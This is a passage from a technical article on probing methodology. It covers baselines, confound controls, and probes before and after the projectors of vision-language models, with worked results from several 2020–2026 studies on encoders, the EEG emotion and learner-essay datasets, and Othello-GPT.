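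A simpler baseline trains a classifier on a few surface features of the input, such as the length of a text or the average colour of a photograph, without using the encoder. If this classifier does as well as the probe does with the encoder's vectors, the probe may be using only length or colour.

### What the encoder adds to a baseline

The usual way to use a baseline is to subtract its score. If $B$ is the baseline's vector, $h$ is the encoder's and $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a probe's performance, the difference is

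$$\mathrm{Perf}(h) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

Subtracting the probe score of plain word vectors from that of a representation can mislead when the two contain different information about the category. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the difference would be negative, even though the representation would contain exactly the information the word vectors lack.

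In *conditional probing*, both probes receive the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The brackets concatenate two vectors, and zeros replace $h$ in the second probe. The result now reflects what the encoder's vector adds to the baseline, and information that only the baseline has does not lower it. If $\mathrm{Perf}$ is the negative of the average penalty, the result estimates how much usable information the encoder adds.

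For part of speech, subtracting the score of ELMo's word vectors from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent gap between the layers came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already supplied.

This is a good way to measure what an encoder contributes, but it is the wrong score for a projector that receives only $h$. If the category is the XOR of one bit in $B$ and another in $h$, a non-linear probe given both would find that $h$ adds a full bit, although $h$ alone doesn't help predict the category. The projector's limits depend on the plain score, $\mathrm{Perf}(h)$.

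### When another variable fixes the label

If a second variable only partly overlaps with the category, researchers can train control probes on labels shuffled within each value of that variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control with hidden states from a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

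The method fails when the second variable determines the label completely. In some datasets for reading emotions from EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp), volunteers watch video clips, and the designers have assigned one emotion to each clip. Every recording of a clip has the same label, so shuffling within clips changes nothing. Researchers usually test on people who were not in the training data, but those people watch the same clips, so a system that can identify the clip from the brain signals can give the correct label without detecting the emotion.

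Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published encoders for this shortcut. On a dataset of 24 positive and negative clips, linear probes on the frozen encoders identified the clip for 27% to 59% of recordings from new people, compared with 4.2% by chance. If an encoder captured only the emotion, a probe could reach at most 8.3%, because its choice among the 12 clips with that emotion would be random.

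To see whether the published scores depended on the shortcut, Xu and Plataniotis retrained each method's classifier on the frozen encoder and tested it on new people watching clips absent from the classifier's training data. For comparison, they also tested it on new people watching clips the classifier had trained on, keeping the number of training clips the same. They then repeated both tests with permuted training labels.

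| Encoder | Familiar clips | New clips | Familiar clips, permuted | New clips, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.72% | 60.21% | 55.33% | 61.71% |
| MSHCL | 76.42% | 74.02% | 55.43% | 58.37% |
| DAEST | 81.76% | 61.01% | 54.73% | 60.10% |

The permuted scores should be near 50%, but they are higher because each published method uses the test data to choose its best training round. This inflates scores more when the test set is small, as it was for the new clips. Xu and Plataniotis corrected for this by subtracting the permuted drop from the real drop. For CLISA, the real drop was 11.5 points and the permuted drop was −6.4, so the corrected drop was 17.9. Across all three datasets they analysed, the corrected drops ranged from 2 to 44 points.

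They call these figures lower bounds because the encoders had trained on every clip, but that may be too confident. The correction assumes that choosing the best round inflates scores equally for real and permuted labels, and a separate validation set would have made that assumption unnecessary. The table supports their main point even without the correction. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with permuted labels as with real ones, so there is almost no sign that they detect emotion. MSHCL's vectors also reveal the clip at six times chance, but it stayed more than 15 points ahead of its permuted score, so a shortcut can be available without accounting for most of the score.

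### When the signal stays behind in the dataset

Holding out one known variable doesn't control for the others that come with a dataset, such as its topics, its equipment or the habits of the people who labelled it. The broadest control is to hold out the whole dataset and test the probe on it.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed for language proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages and graded from beginner to advanced. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models that turn text into vectors. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises an error by the square of its distance on the scale.

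The best probes scored about 0.7 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of nine collections. As a surface baseline, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used a classifier that received only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Same mixture | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
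| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The models' vectors were barely more useful than three measurements of length on a collection left out of training. Larger models and non-linear probes did not prevent this drop in performance.

Part of the original score probably came from recognising the collection. Nearly all the Italian essays are at the second or third of the five levels, for example, while about three quarters of the essays in one of the English collections are at the top two. Based on the published counts, someone who knew only which collection an essay came from and guessed that collection's average level would score about 0.23. The essay's topic may also have raised the score, since learners at different levels often answer different exam questions.

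Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a proficiency measure that works across languages. Their results support this for the probes they trained but don't show that the vectors lack such a measure. Five of the nine collections are the only ones in their language, so holding out any of them also meant testing on a new language. The grades are also not equivalent across collections. In one collection they reflect the course the learner was attending, and in another they come from judges who compared essays in pairs. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would score lower when the grading standard changed.

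### What is left of the claim about the projector

The claim that a projector could extract the category still holds if an untrained encoder or a surface feature matches the probe's score. If average colour is enough to identify a flower and the encoder's vectors preserve it, a projector can use it too. The probe's score is then not evidence that training taught the encoder the species, but the fault is still downstream. A memorising probe defeats the claim only if the projector is less capable than the probe. If they are equally capable, the claim holds for new examples of the words or plants in the training data, and a test with grouped folds is needed to show whether it extends to other words or plants.

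A variable correlated with the category is a more serious problem. A projector could reproduce DAEST's answers on familiar clips, but a developer who retrained it on those answers would get a model that recognises 24 videos rather than emotions. The evidence for emotion is how far accuracy on new clips exceeds the permuted score, which is about one point for DAEST and 16 for MSHCL. Similarly, if a flower probe's photographs show each species against its own background, its score supports a claim about backgrounds as well as one about flowers until someone tests it on photographs with other backgrounds.

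When a probe relies on a signal specific to its dataset, its result supports a claim only about similar inputs. The proficiency probes still show that a later layer could grade new essays from the same nine collections fairly well. That may be all a language school needs if its students always take the same exam. Developers of a general-purpose model need the score on sources outside the probe's training data, which was 0.379 for these probes.

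## What probes before and after a projector have found

A second probe, on the projector's output, can narrow down where a downstream fault lies. If the score is high before the projector and at chance after it, the projector has probably removed the category or encoded it in a form the probe can't read. If both scores are high and the model still answers wrongly, the fault lies after the projector.

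Few studies cleanly compare probes before and after the projector. Some probe only one side, some give the two probes different tokens, and one of the best-known studies measures distances between images without training a probe.

### A projector that learned to discard

The clearest example of a projector losing information comes from SimCLR, a method for training image encoders without labels or a language model. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, using changes such as cropping and colour shifts. It trains the network to give similar vectors to copies of the same photograph and different vectors to copies of different photographs. A small non-linear network, called the projection head, sits between the encoder and this training objective. After training, developers discard the head and keep the encoder.

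Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and found that vectors from before the projection head were more than 10 points better for recognising objects than vectors from after it. To find out why, they trained small non-linear probes on both sets of vectors to detect how an image had been altered.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
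|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The rotation score fell to chance after the projection head. The training objective explains this drop. If two copies of a photograph can differ in orientation, any trace of orientation in the final vectors makes the copies less alike, so training pushes the head to remove it. Width doesn't explain the drop, because the vectors had 2,048 components both before and after the head. The head didn't remove all information equally, and it kept most of the difference between colour and greyscale.

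This failed probe is better evidence of a loss than most, because the same kind of probe had succeeded at the same task with the same number of components one step earlier. Information about rotation might remain in the head's output in a more complicated form, but the head at least made it much harder to find.

Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, attribute such losses to a mismatch between the task a network is trained on and the task it is later used for. The last layers specialise in the training task, so the best layer to read from depends on the training setup, the data and the later task. Removing the last layers helps less when the two tasks are more similar.

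SimCLR shows that a projector can destroy a readable category, but it is a poor guide to how often projectors in vision-language models do so. Unlike SimCLR's projector, those projectors are trained to predict text, which doesn't reward them for removing a category.

### Neighbours can change while the category stays

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, looked for losses in three vision-language models by comparing each image's nearest neighbours before and after the projector. For an image $x$, their overlap ratio is

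$$\mathcal{R}(x,k) = \frac{\left|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\right|}{k}$$

where $N_{\text{before}}(x,k)$ is the set of the $k$ images whose encoder vectors lie closest to that of $x$, and $N_{\text{after}}(x,k)$ is the same for the projector's output. If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the ratio is 0.67.

Li and colleagues report that projection changes 40–60% of a vector's nearest neighbours in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. To test whether these changes did harm, they used the vectors to search a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In the table, "top 1" is the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same species, and "top 5" is the share with at least one photograph of the same species among the nearest five.

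| Model | Neighbour overlap | Top 1, before | Top 1, after | Top 5, before | Top 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.34% | 6.16% | 21.82% | 17.22% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.10% | 10.87% | 30.81% | 25.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.23% | 10.65% | 11.74% | 26.44% |

Qwen2.5-VL, the model whose neighbours changed most, also improved most. Its projector more than doubled both scores. The projector can't have added information about the species, so it must have moved the vectors for birds of the same species closer together. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

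A small example shows why neighbours are a poor test for a category. Suppose a representation has two components, and the category is "yes" when the first is above 1.5. Images P, Q and R are at $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,0)$, so P's nearest neighbour is Q. If the projector multiplies the second component by 10, Q moves to $(0,10)$ and P's nearest neighbour becomes R. P's neighbour overlap for $k=1$ is then zero, but the same linear probe works as well as before because the first component hasn't changed.

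Conversely, a projector can delete the component that a category depends on and leave almost every neighbour in place, if that component is so small that it hardly affects any distance. Distances combine all the ways in which images differ, weighted by size, whereas a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. LLaVA's drop from 21.82% to 17.22% in the bird search therefore doesn't show whether a probe for bird species would also do worse after the projector, and Li and colleagues didn't train one. They cite the probing work of Zhang, Unell and colleagues as evidence that the information needed for classification survives in such models.

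They also trained networks to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors, standardised with the dataset's mean and standard deviation, from the projector's output. On one set of photographs, the average loss was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. If the loss is an average over components, as its size suggests, then always predicting the mean vector would give a loss of about 1, and the network for Qwen2.5-VL recovered nothing useful. Yet finding birds worked better with Qwen's projector output than with the encoder's vectors, and all the output's information about birds came from those vectors. The reconstruction network therefore probably failed to recover information that was there.

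In Li and colleagues' own check on LLaVA, the reconstruction loss depended on the network used. A simple network with 27 million parameters reached a loss of 0.050 on photographs taken by blind people, while a transformer with 40 million reached only 0.237 from the same projector outputs. The networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both transformers, so some of the difference between models may come from the choice of reconstruction network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate information lost in the projector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

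That problem matters less within a single model. Images that were harder to reconstruct tended to get worse captions from Idefics2 and LLaVA, with rank correlations of about −0.2 and −0.1, but there was no correlation for Qwen2.5-VL. When answering questions about photographs, LLaVA made more mistakes if reconstruction loss was high in the patches that contained the answer, but not if it was high elsewhere. This suggests that LLaVA's projector blurs some details that matter, but the evidence is correlational. Small or cluttered details could be both hard to reconstruct and hard for the language model to interpret.

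### Circles and lines that survive the projector

A study of much simpler images did train probes on both sides of the projector. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) built seven tasks that people find trivial, such as counting overlapping circles or naming the letter circled in red in a word. Four leading commercial models of the time averaged 58% on them.

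The researchers probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion, on the two simplest tasks. One task is to decide whether two filled circles overlap or touch. The other is to count how often two bent lines cross, which can be 0, 1 or 2 times. They drew 11,100 images of circles and 6,300 of lines, and kept 1,110 of the circle images and 945 of the line images for testing. They averaged each image's patch vectors and trained logistic regression on the averages, once with vectors from just before the projector and once with vectors from just after it.

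| Task | Guessing | Probe before | Probe after | Full models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | 50% | 99.8–100% | 99.7–100% | 73.2–83.6% |
| Line crossings | 33.3% | 99.5–100% | 99.6–100% | 33.1–37.8% |

On the line task, both models' accuracy was close to chance, although a linear probe on the vectors entering the language model gives the right answer almost every time. LLaVA-OneVision's projector reduces each vector from 1,152 components to 896, so it must lose some information, but it preserved these two distinctions.

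The high scores don't seem to come from memorised layouts. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe only on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped, it was also perfect on circles that were further apart or overlapped more. A probe trained on the easy images did much worse on the close ones. Both results would be expected if the vectors have a readable direction for overlap and a rough approximation of it is enough to separate the easy examples.

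The comparison with the full models is less controlled. They were tested on the benchmark's own images, while the probe was tested on new images of the same type. The probe also trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the models saw none. Still, a lack of examples doesn't easily explain why a model that can follow the question would count crossings no better than chance.

Another comparison in the paper supports the diagnosis without using a probe. The 0.5-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same 400-million-parameter encoder design. In one pair of these models, the larger was more accurate than the smaller at identifying the ringed letter (38.1% against 6.3%) and on the circles (83.5% against 73.2%) and lines (45.3% against 33.1%). A larger language model evidently extracts more from similar vectors, though it is still much less accurate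 than the probe.

### Scatter plots and the wrong tokens

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion with a richer task, but the two sides of its comparison don't match. The researchers drew 768 scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes and asked three models questions about them, including the coordinates of a named shape. LLaVA-OneVision 7B gave the right coordinates 41.9% of the time, Llama-3.2 11B 63.9% and InternVL3 14B 91.5%.

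They trained 16 linear probes at each layer, one for each combination of colour and shape, on 1,200 images and tested them on 400 more. The test images put shapes at combinations of $x$ and $y$ that never occurred in training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising whole positions. The probes were 100% accurate in all three encoders, but most scores were lower in the language models. LLaVA-OneVision's dropped sharply and never recovered, Llama's rose from layer to layer without reaching the encoder's level, and InternVL3's stayed fairly high.

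The probes before and after the projector received different inputs, so the drop in scores doesn't show that the projector lost the coordinates. The paper interprets the drop roughly as a loss at the handover from vision to language. The vision probe received every patch vector of the image, which for Llama-3.2 means 1,601 patches with 1,280 components each, or about two million numbers. The language probe received only the vectors of the words in the prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the projector's output enters the language model as separate image tokens, which could still contain the coordinates intact when the probe on the words fails. The low scores show only that the language model hadn't copied the coordinates into the prompt's tokens in a linear form.

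Other results in the study indicate that the problem was getting the coordinates out of the image. When the researchers wrote the correct coordinates into the model's reasoning, Llama and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic questions, such as finding the leftmost point, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A probe on the projector's output would have shown whether the coordinates were present there.

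### Diagrams, one patch at a time

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed image tokens both before and after the projector. They drew diagrams of five labelled nodes connected by arrows and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 11 properties, including the colour of node A, the number of arrows, and the direction of the arrow between A and B. The model named the colour of an arrow correctly 80.6% of the time, where chance was 12.5%. But it was right only 53.9% of the time about an arrow's direction and 55.9% of the time about whether a path of several arrows existed, where chance was 50% for both.

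Each probe received the vector of a single patch, and a layer's score was that of its best patch. Node A was always in the same place in the test diagrams, so a probe could be right by detecting only the colour in the patch at that position. Probes had relied on such colour cues in pilot runs, so the researchers added training diagrams in which the target node or arrow was missing and the correct answer was "absent". These examples required the probe to distinguish the target from other objects as well as detect colour.

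Probe scores just after the projector were nearly identical to those in the encoder's last layer. This held both for properties that the probes could read well, such as node colour and the counts, and for those they couldn't. Scores for the existence and direction of arrows stayed close to chance in every layer of the encoder. These low scores are more convincing because each is the best from many patches, which biases the scores upward.

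Inside the language model, probes for most properties suddenly improved at the words of the question that name the two nodes, and the direction of an arrow became readable there. The diagrams were synthetic and the answers balanced, so the language model couldn't have guessed the direction from the wording. It must have received this information through the encoder and the projector, even though linear probes hadn't found it in the encoder. The encoder's patches presumably held the direction jointly, with no single patch containing enough of it for a linear probe to read.

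Yoshida and colleagues therefore found a category that looked absent both before and after the projector but was detectable further downstream. The language model had converted it into a form that a linear probe could read from the words, but the model's answers were still close to chance, so the remaining fault lies between the words and the answer. The evidence is weaker for paths of several arrows, because the probes on the words were only slightly above chance.

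### Colour grids with a probe on one side

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, asked models to convert a grid of coloured squares into a table of numbers, with one number per colour. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so grids with more squares had smaller squares. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

Qwen3-VL-8B got every square right on 2 × 2 grids, 71.2% on 4 × 4 grids and 35.0% on 12 × 12 grids. InternVL3.5-8B did better, but neither model could copy a 9 × 9 grid without a mistake. The researchers trained a small convolutional probe, which combines neighbouring patches, on each frozen encoder's output. Both probes got 100% of the squares right on 32 × 32 grids.

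This gap is large, but the study probes only the representations before the projector. Both models then compress the patches into fewer tokens, and Qwen's projector merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one. On a 32 × 32 grid every patch holds exactly one square, so each merged token has to encode four colours and their arrangement. The study doesn't test whether this information survives the merge. The merge seems unlikely to explain the whole loss on a 12 × 12 grid, where each square covers several patches.

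Part of the gap may come from writing out the answer. The probe predicts all the squares at once, while the language model must write 144 numbers in order for a 12 × 12 grid. If it skips one, the numbers after it can end up in the wrong place even if their colours are right. The open models' errors partly fit this explanation, because accuracy generally fell towards the right of the grid and then down it, following the order of writing. The researchers could separate seeing from writing by asking for the colour of one named square at a time.

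As with the ringed letters, a larger language model helps. Qwen3-VL-32B uses an encoder of the same type and size as the 8B model and got 62.4% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids. In the InternVL family, the step from 14 to 38 billion parameters also brought a much larger encoder. The probe's score on 64 × 64 grids rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, but the full model's score on 12 × 12 grids fell from 46.2% to 39.6%, so making the vectors more readable to a probe doesn't help if the later layers can't use the information.

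### Distinctions the encoder may lack

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence against the encoders. They searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, places far apart (below 0.6). The images in each pair differ in ways people see at once, such as which way an animal faces. The researchers built a test from 150 such pairs, in which a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the question correctly for both images. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4V scored 38.7%, while guessing would score 25%.

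The researchers also tested CLIP models directly by having them match such images with descriptions. Larger models and more training data helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference. When they fed a vision-language model features from DINOv2 alongside those from CLIP, the model did better on the pairs. These results fit the view that CLIP had dropped the distinctions.

High cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for two images doesn't establish that the image encoder misses the difference between them, because a linear probe can still separate very similar vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, and the distance between them is about 0.32. Suppose that facing left or right moves every image's vector by 0.16 in one direction or the other along the same line, and that little else varies along that line. A linear probe would then tell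 left from right every time, even though the cosine similarity of each pair is about 0.95. Matching images with descriptions can't replace the probe, since it fails if CLIP's *text* encoder doesn't distinguish "facing left" from "facing right". Showing that the image encoder lacks the distinction would require training probes for it on many labelled images, and even then a low score would need further support.

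The colour grids come closer to showing such a limit. The probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder fell to 72.3% on 48 × 48 grids and 54.8% on 64 × 64 grids. Lack of storage space can't explain the drop, because the encoder has 1,152 numbers to record each patch. At 64 × 64, a patch contains only four squares in three possible colours, which makes 81 combinations, or 6.3 bits. Apparently, the encoder either never learned to distinguish details that small or stores them in a form the probe can't use.

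Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to attribute the probe's errors to the encoder. The errors cluster at the same places in the image at every grid size, which would be odd if the probe merely had too few training examples. And the same kind of probe scores much higher after the encoder has been trained further, so it can read small squares when the encoder represents them well. On 32 × 32 grids, a probe on the original SigLIP2 encoder got 75.4% of the squares right, while a probe on the version that Qwen's developers had trained further as part of their model got 100%. On 48 × 48 grids, the score for the smaller InternVL encoder rose from 70.9% to 98.8%.

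Someone who probed the original SigLIP2 instead of the version inside Qwen3-VL would have wrongly attributed failures on a quarter of the squares in 32 × 32 grids to the encoder.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the results for vision-language models side by side, with the way each probe read the image.

| Task | What the probe read | Before the projector | After it | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
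| Bird species (Li and colleagues) | Distances only, no probe | 12–31% (top 5) | 17–26% (top 5) | Not tested |
| Line crossings (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues) | Average of all patches | 99.5–100% | 99.6–100% | 33–38% |
| Scatter-plot positions | All patches, side by side | 100% | Not tested on image tokens | 42–92% |
| Arrow direction (Yoshida and colleagues) | One patch at a time | Near chance | Near chance | 53.9% |
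| Colour grid, Qwen3-VL-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Neighbouring patches together | 100% (32 × 32) | Not tested | 35.0% (12 × 12) |

Much of the disagreement about encoders comes from pooling. Line crossings and arrow directions are both relations between thin lines, but probes detect the crossings almost perfectly and the directions hardly at all. The crossing probe used an average over the whole image, whereas the arrow probe used a single patch. The scatter-plot study gives one reason this matters. Its researchers swapped patch vectors between two images to see which patches determined the model's answer. In the encoder's earliest layer, swapping the patches that contained data points always changed the answer as expected. In deeper layers those patches mattered less, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either the data points or the background alone. The encoder had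 spread the information across the image, so a probe on one patch could not recover it.

The tasks also differ in how much searching they require. An image of two lines contains only one relation, so the probe doesn't have to select one. A diagram with five nodes has several possible arrows, and the probe has to find the one between A and B. The scatter-plot study avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each shape. Averaging the patches would probably not have been enough for the arrows, because it mixes the arrow from A to B with all the others.

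*Lost in Embeddings* seems to contradict the other studies because it measured distances, which change whenever a projector stretches or shrinks a direction. It found large changes at the projector, whereas the two studies that trained probes on image tokens on both sides found almost no change in what the probes could decode. The evidence that projectors in vision-language models destroy categories is therefore weak. The evidence is also narrow, because both probing studies used clean drawings with a few simple shapes. A projector could preserve line crossings and still blur the markings that separate two species of sparrow. None of these studies trained species probes on both sides of the projector, although the bird photographs would have been suitable.

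Retraining gives mixed support to the view that the failure occurs downstream. On the scatter plots, training on 100,000 examples raised accuracy on positions from 63.9% to 91.7% for Llama-3.2, from 41.9% to 88.0% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 91.5% to 99.2% for InternVL3. The researchers updated every weight in the model, including the encoder's, so they can't attribute the gain to the later layers alone, even though the encoders already contained the positions before retraining. Lee and colleagues' video experiment is stronger evidence because they kept the encoder frozen.

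Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned another model, Bunny, to judge whether circles overlap. Before fine-tuning, Bunny scored 17.1%. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question, so many of its answers were probably unusable, or it was strongly biased towards the wrong one. After fine-tuning on between 10,000 and 100,000 images, its accuracy never rose above 36.8%, and with 50,000 images it sometimes stopped producing answers altogether. The training loss was close to zero throughout, which suggests that the model had memorised its training images. The researchers didn't probe Bunny's encoder, so the failure could come from the encoder, the projector, the language model or the fine-tuning.

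## Why a probe can fail when the category is there

A probe can score low even when the category is present. So if Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had probed Bunny's encoder and got a low score, they couldn't have concluded that the encoder was at fault. Researchers have traced enough of these probe failures to list the usual causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The probe fits its training examples but not the general pattern. | Add examples and plot the score against their number. |
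| Pooled input | Averaging mixes the vectors that hold the category with all the others. | Give the probe the separate vectors. |
| Labels in the wrong coordinates | The network stores an equivalent variable under a different description. | Relabel the examples. |
| Non-linear code | The category depends on combinations of components. | Use a probe that can compute them. |
| Unsuitable probe design | The probe can't read this kind of label from these vectors at all. | Test it on something known to be there. |
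| Coarse measurement | The recorded numbers average over the units that carry the category. | Record the units separately. |

Training can also simply go wrong, most often with non-linear probes.

Each remedy changes the probe's examples, input, labels or type of classifier. Unless the change only adds examples, a later success supports a different claim and doesn't make the earlier score wrong. An engineer then has to check that the new claim still describes something the projector could do.

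### Eighty objects and an averaged picture

BedBench, a 2026 benchmark of questions about three-dimensional objects, includes a task in which a model sees an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. It must count the blocks of each of 12 colours, and its answer is correct only if all 12 counts are right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best of 16 vision-language models and 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

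The researchers first averaged the patch vectors of each view, joined the two averages and trained a linear regression probe on the result, with a penalty on large weights. They used 100 objects in five grouped folds and compared the results with 1,000 shuffles of the labels. Across 14 frozen encoders, these probes recovered all the counts for at most 3.5% of the objects, about as rarely as the full models did. This poor performance doesn't by itself show that the encoders had lost the counts.

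They then generated 800 more objects for training and 100 for validation, and kept the original 100 for testing. They also replaced the plain average with an attention probe. In its simplest form, such a probe takes a weighted average of the patch vectors $h_i$:

$$\sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

The probe learns the vector $q$, and patches whose vectors align with $q$ get most of the weight. BedBench's version learns eight such vectors and passes the results to a small network that outputs the 12 counts. This probe got every count right for 61.7% of the objects on Qwen's encoder and for 65.0% after the projector.

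Both the number of examples and the probe's design changed between these two scores, so they don't show which change mattered. The researchers also ran the averaged-vector regression on the larger dataset and repeated everything with fewer training objects. The table gives the share of objects with all counts correct.

| Training objects | Average, Qwen encoder | Attention, Qwen encoder | Attention, after Qwen's projector | Attention, Gemma4-31B encoder |
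|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.0% | 14.7% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| 400 | 17.0% | 42.0% | 49.7% | 29.7% |
| 800 | 21.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 44.7% |

(The regression also trained on the 100 validation objects, which the attention probes used only to decide when to stop training.)

In the first test, the regression on Qwen's encoder scored 1.5%. It had to fit weights for 2,304 numbers per object from about 80 objects in each training set. More examples alone raised its score to 21.0%. Attention added little with 200 objects, but with 800 it added 40 points and brought the score to 61.7%, so both changes were needed. All the attention curves were still rising at 800 objects, so 61.7% is not an upper limit.

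Averaging limits a linear probe in a specific way, because

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i$$

The probe scores an image by averaging one weighted sum per patch. It can't classify each patch's colour and then count the results, because classification is a non-linear step. The researchers tried a probe that can do this, which applies a small network to each patch and adds up the outputs. It reached 77.0% on Qwen's encoder but only 37.3% on Gemma's, below the attention probe's 44.7%. A probe design that works well on one encoder can therefore understate the information in another.

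The number of training objects also affects the comparison before and after the projector. With 200 objects, the score after Qwen's projector was nearly twice the score before it. With 800, the gap shrank to about three points, too small to mean much with 100 test objects. The projector apparently put the counts into a form that the probe could learn from fewer examples, rather than recovering counts that the encoder had blurred.

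These scores also show that the counts survived when Qwen's projector merged patches, reducing 676 vectors per view to 169. This is only partial evidence on the question that Zhang and colleagues' colour grids left open, because the arrangement of a grid's colours has to survive too.

The scoring rule made the first failure look worse than it was, because a probe had to get the count for every colour in an object right. Objects had 7.7 colours on average. If errors are independent, a probe that gets each count right 82% of the time gets them all right in about $0.82^{7.7}$, or 22%, of cases. At 94.2% per colour, it gets them all right in 63% of cases. The averaged and attention probes had these per-colour accuracies, and their actual scores of 21.0% and 61.7% are close to the predictions. Even the original probes, trained on 100 objects, had found a signal that the all-or-nothing score mostly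 hid. Their counts were off by 0.40 to 0.62 blocks per colour, compared with about 0.71 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

Retraining supports the diagnosis. The researchers kept Qwen's encoder and projector frozen and trained add-on weights in its language model on the same 800 objects. The model's score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, so the information must have reached the language model through the frozen parts.

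BedBench also contains unexplained failures. Most of the averaged-vector probes for whether an object's silhouette is symmetrical scored about as well as they did with shuffled labels. The researchers didn't repeat that test with more objects or separate patches, so given the result for colours, the low scores are weak evidence about the encoders.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board and flipping each other's discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without ever showing it a board. They then used probes to test whether its internal vectors contained the state of each square (black, white or empty).

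A linear probe can fail because its labels don't match how the model encodes the category. In a model trained on Othello moves, linear probes did poorly at classifying each square as "black", "white" or "empty", and non-linear probes did clearly better. This suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so the board is linearly represented with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

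A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $s$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Whether the disc belongs to the current player is then

$$m = s\,t$$

with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since $t^2 = 1$, the colour is $s = m\,t$. Suppose the model stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. A linear probe can read either of them, but the colour is their product, which makes it an XOR. If black and white move equally often, and a disc of either colour is equally likely to belong to the player on move, then black and white discs have the same average $m$ and the same average $t$. Logistic regression then learns nothing about colour from these two directions.

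The vectors contain the necessary information in this case. A researcher who knew the model's convention could train the black-and-white probe only on positions where black is to move. In those positions $t$ is always 1, so $s = m$ and the probe should succeed with its original labels.

The failure is also easy to misread because both schemes label empty squares the same way. A linear probe trained on the wrong labels can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, so it would beat chance on the three-way task. Its score would suggest that the model represents the board weakly or noisily, when the model in fact represents it clearly in terms of the other labels.

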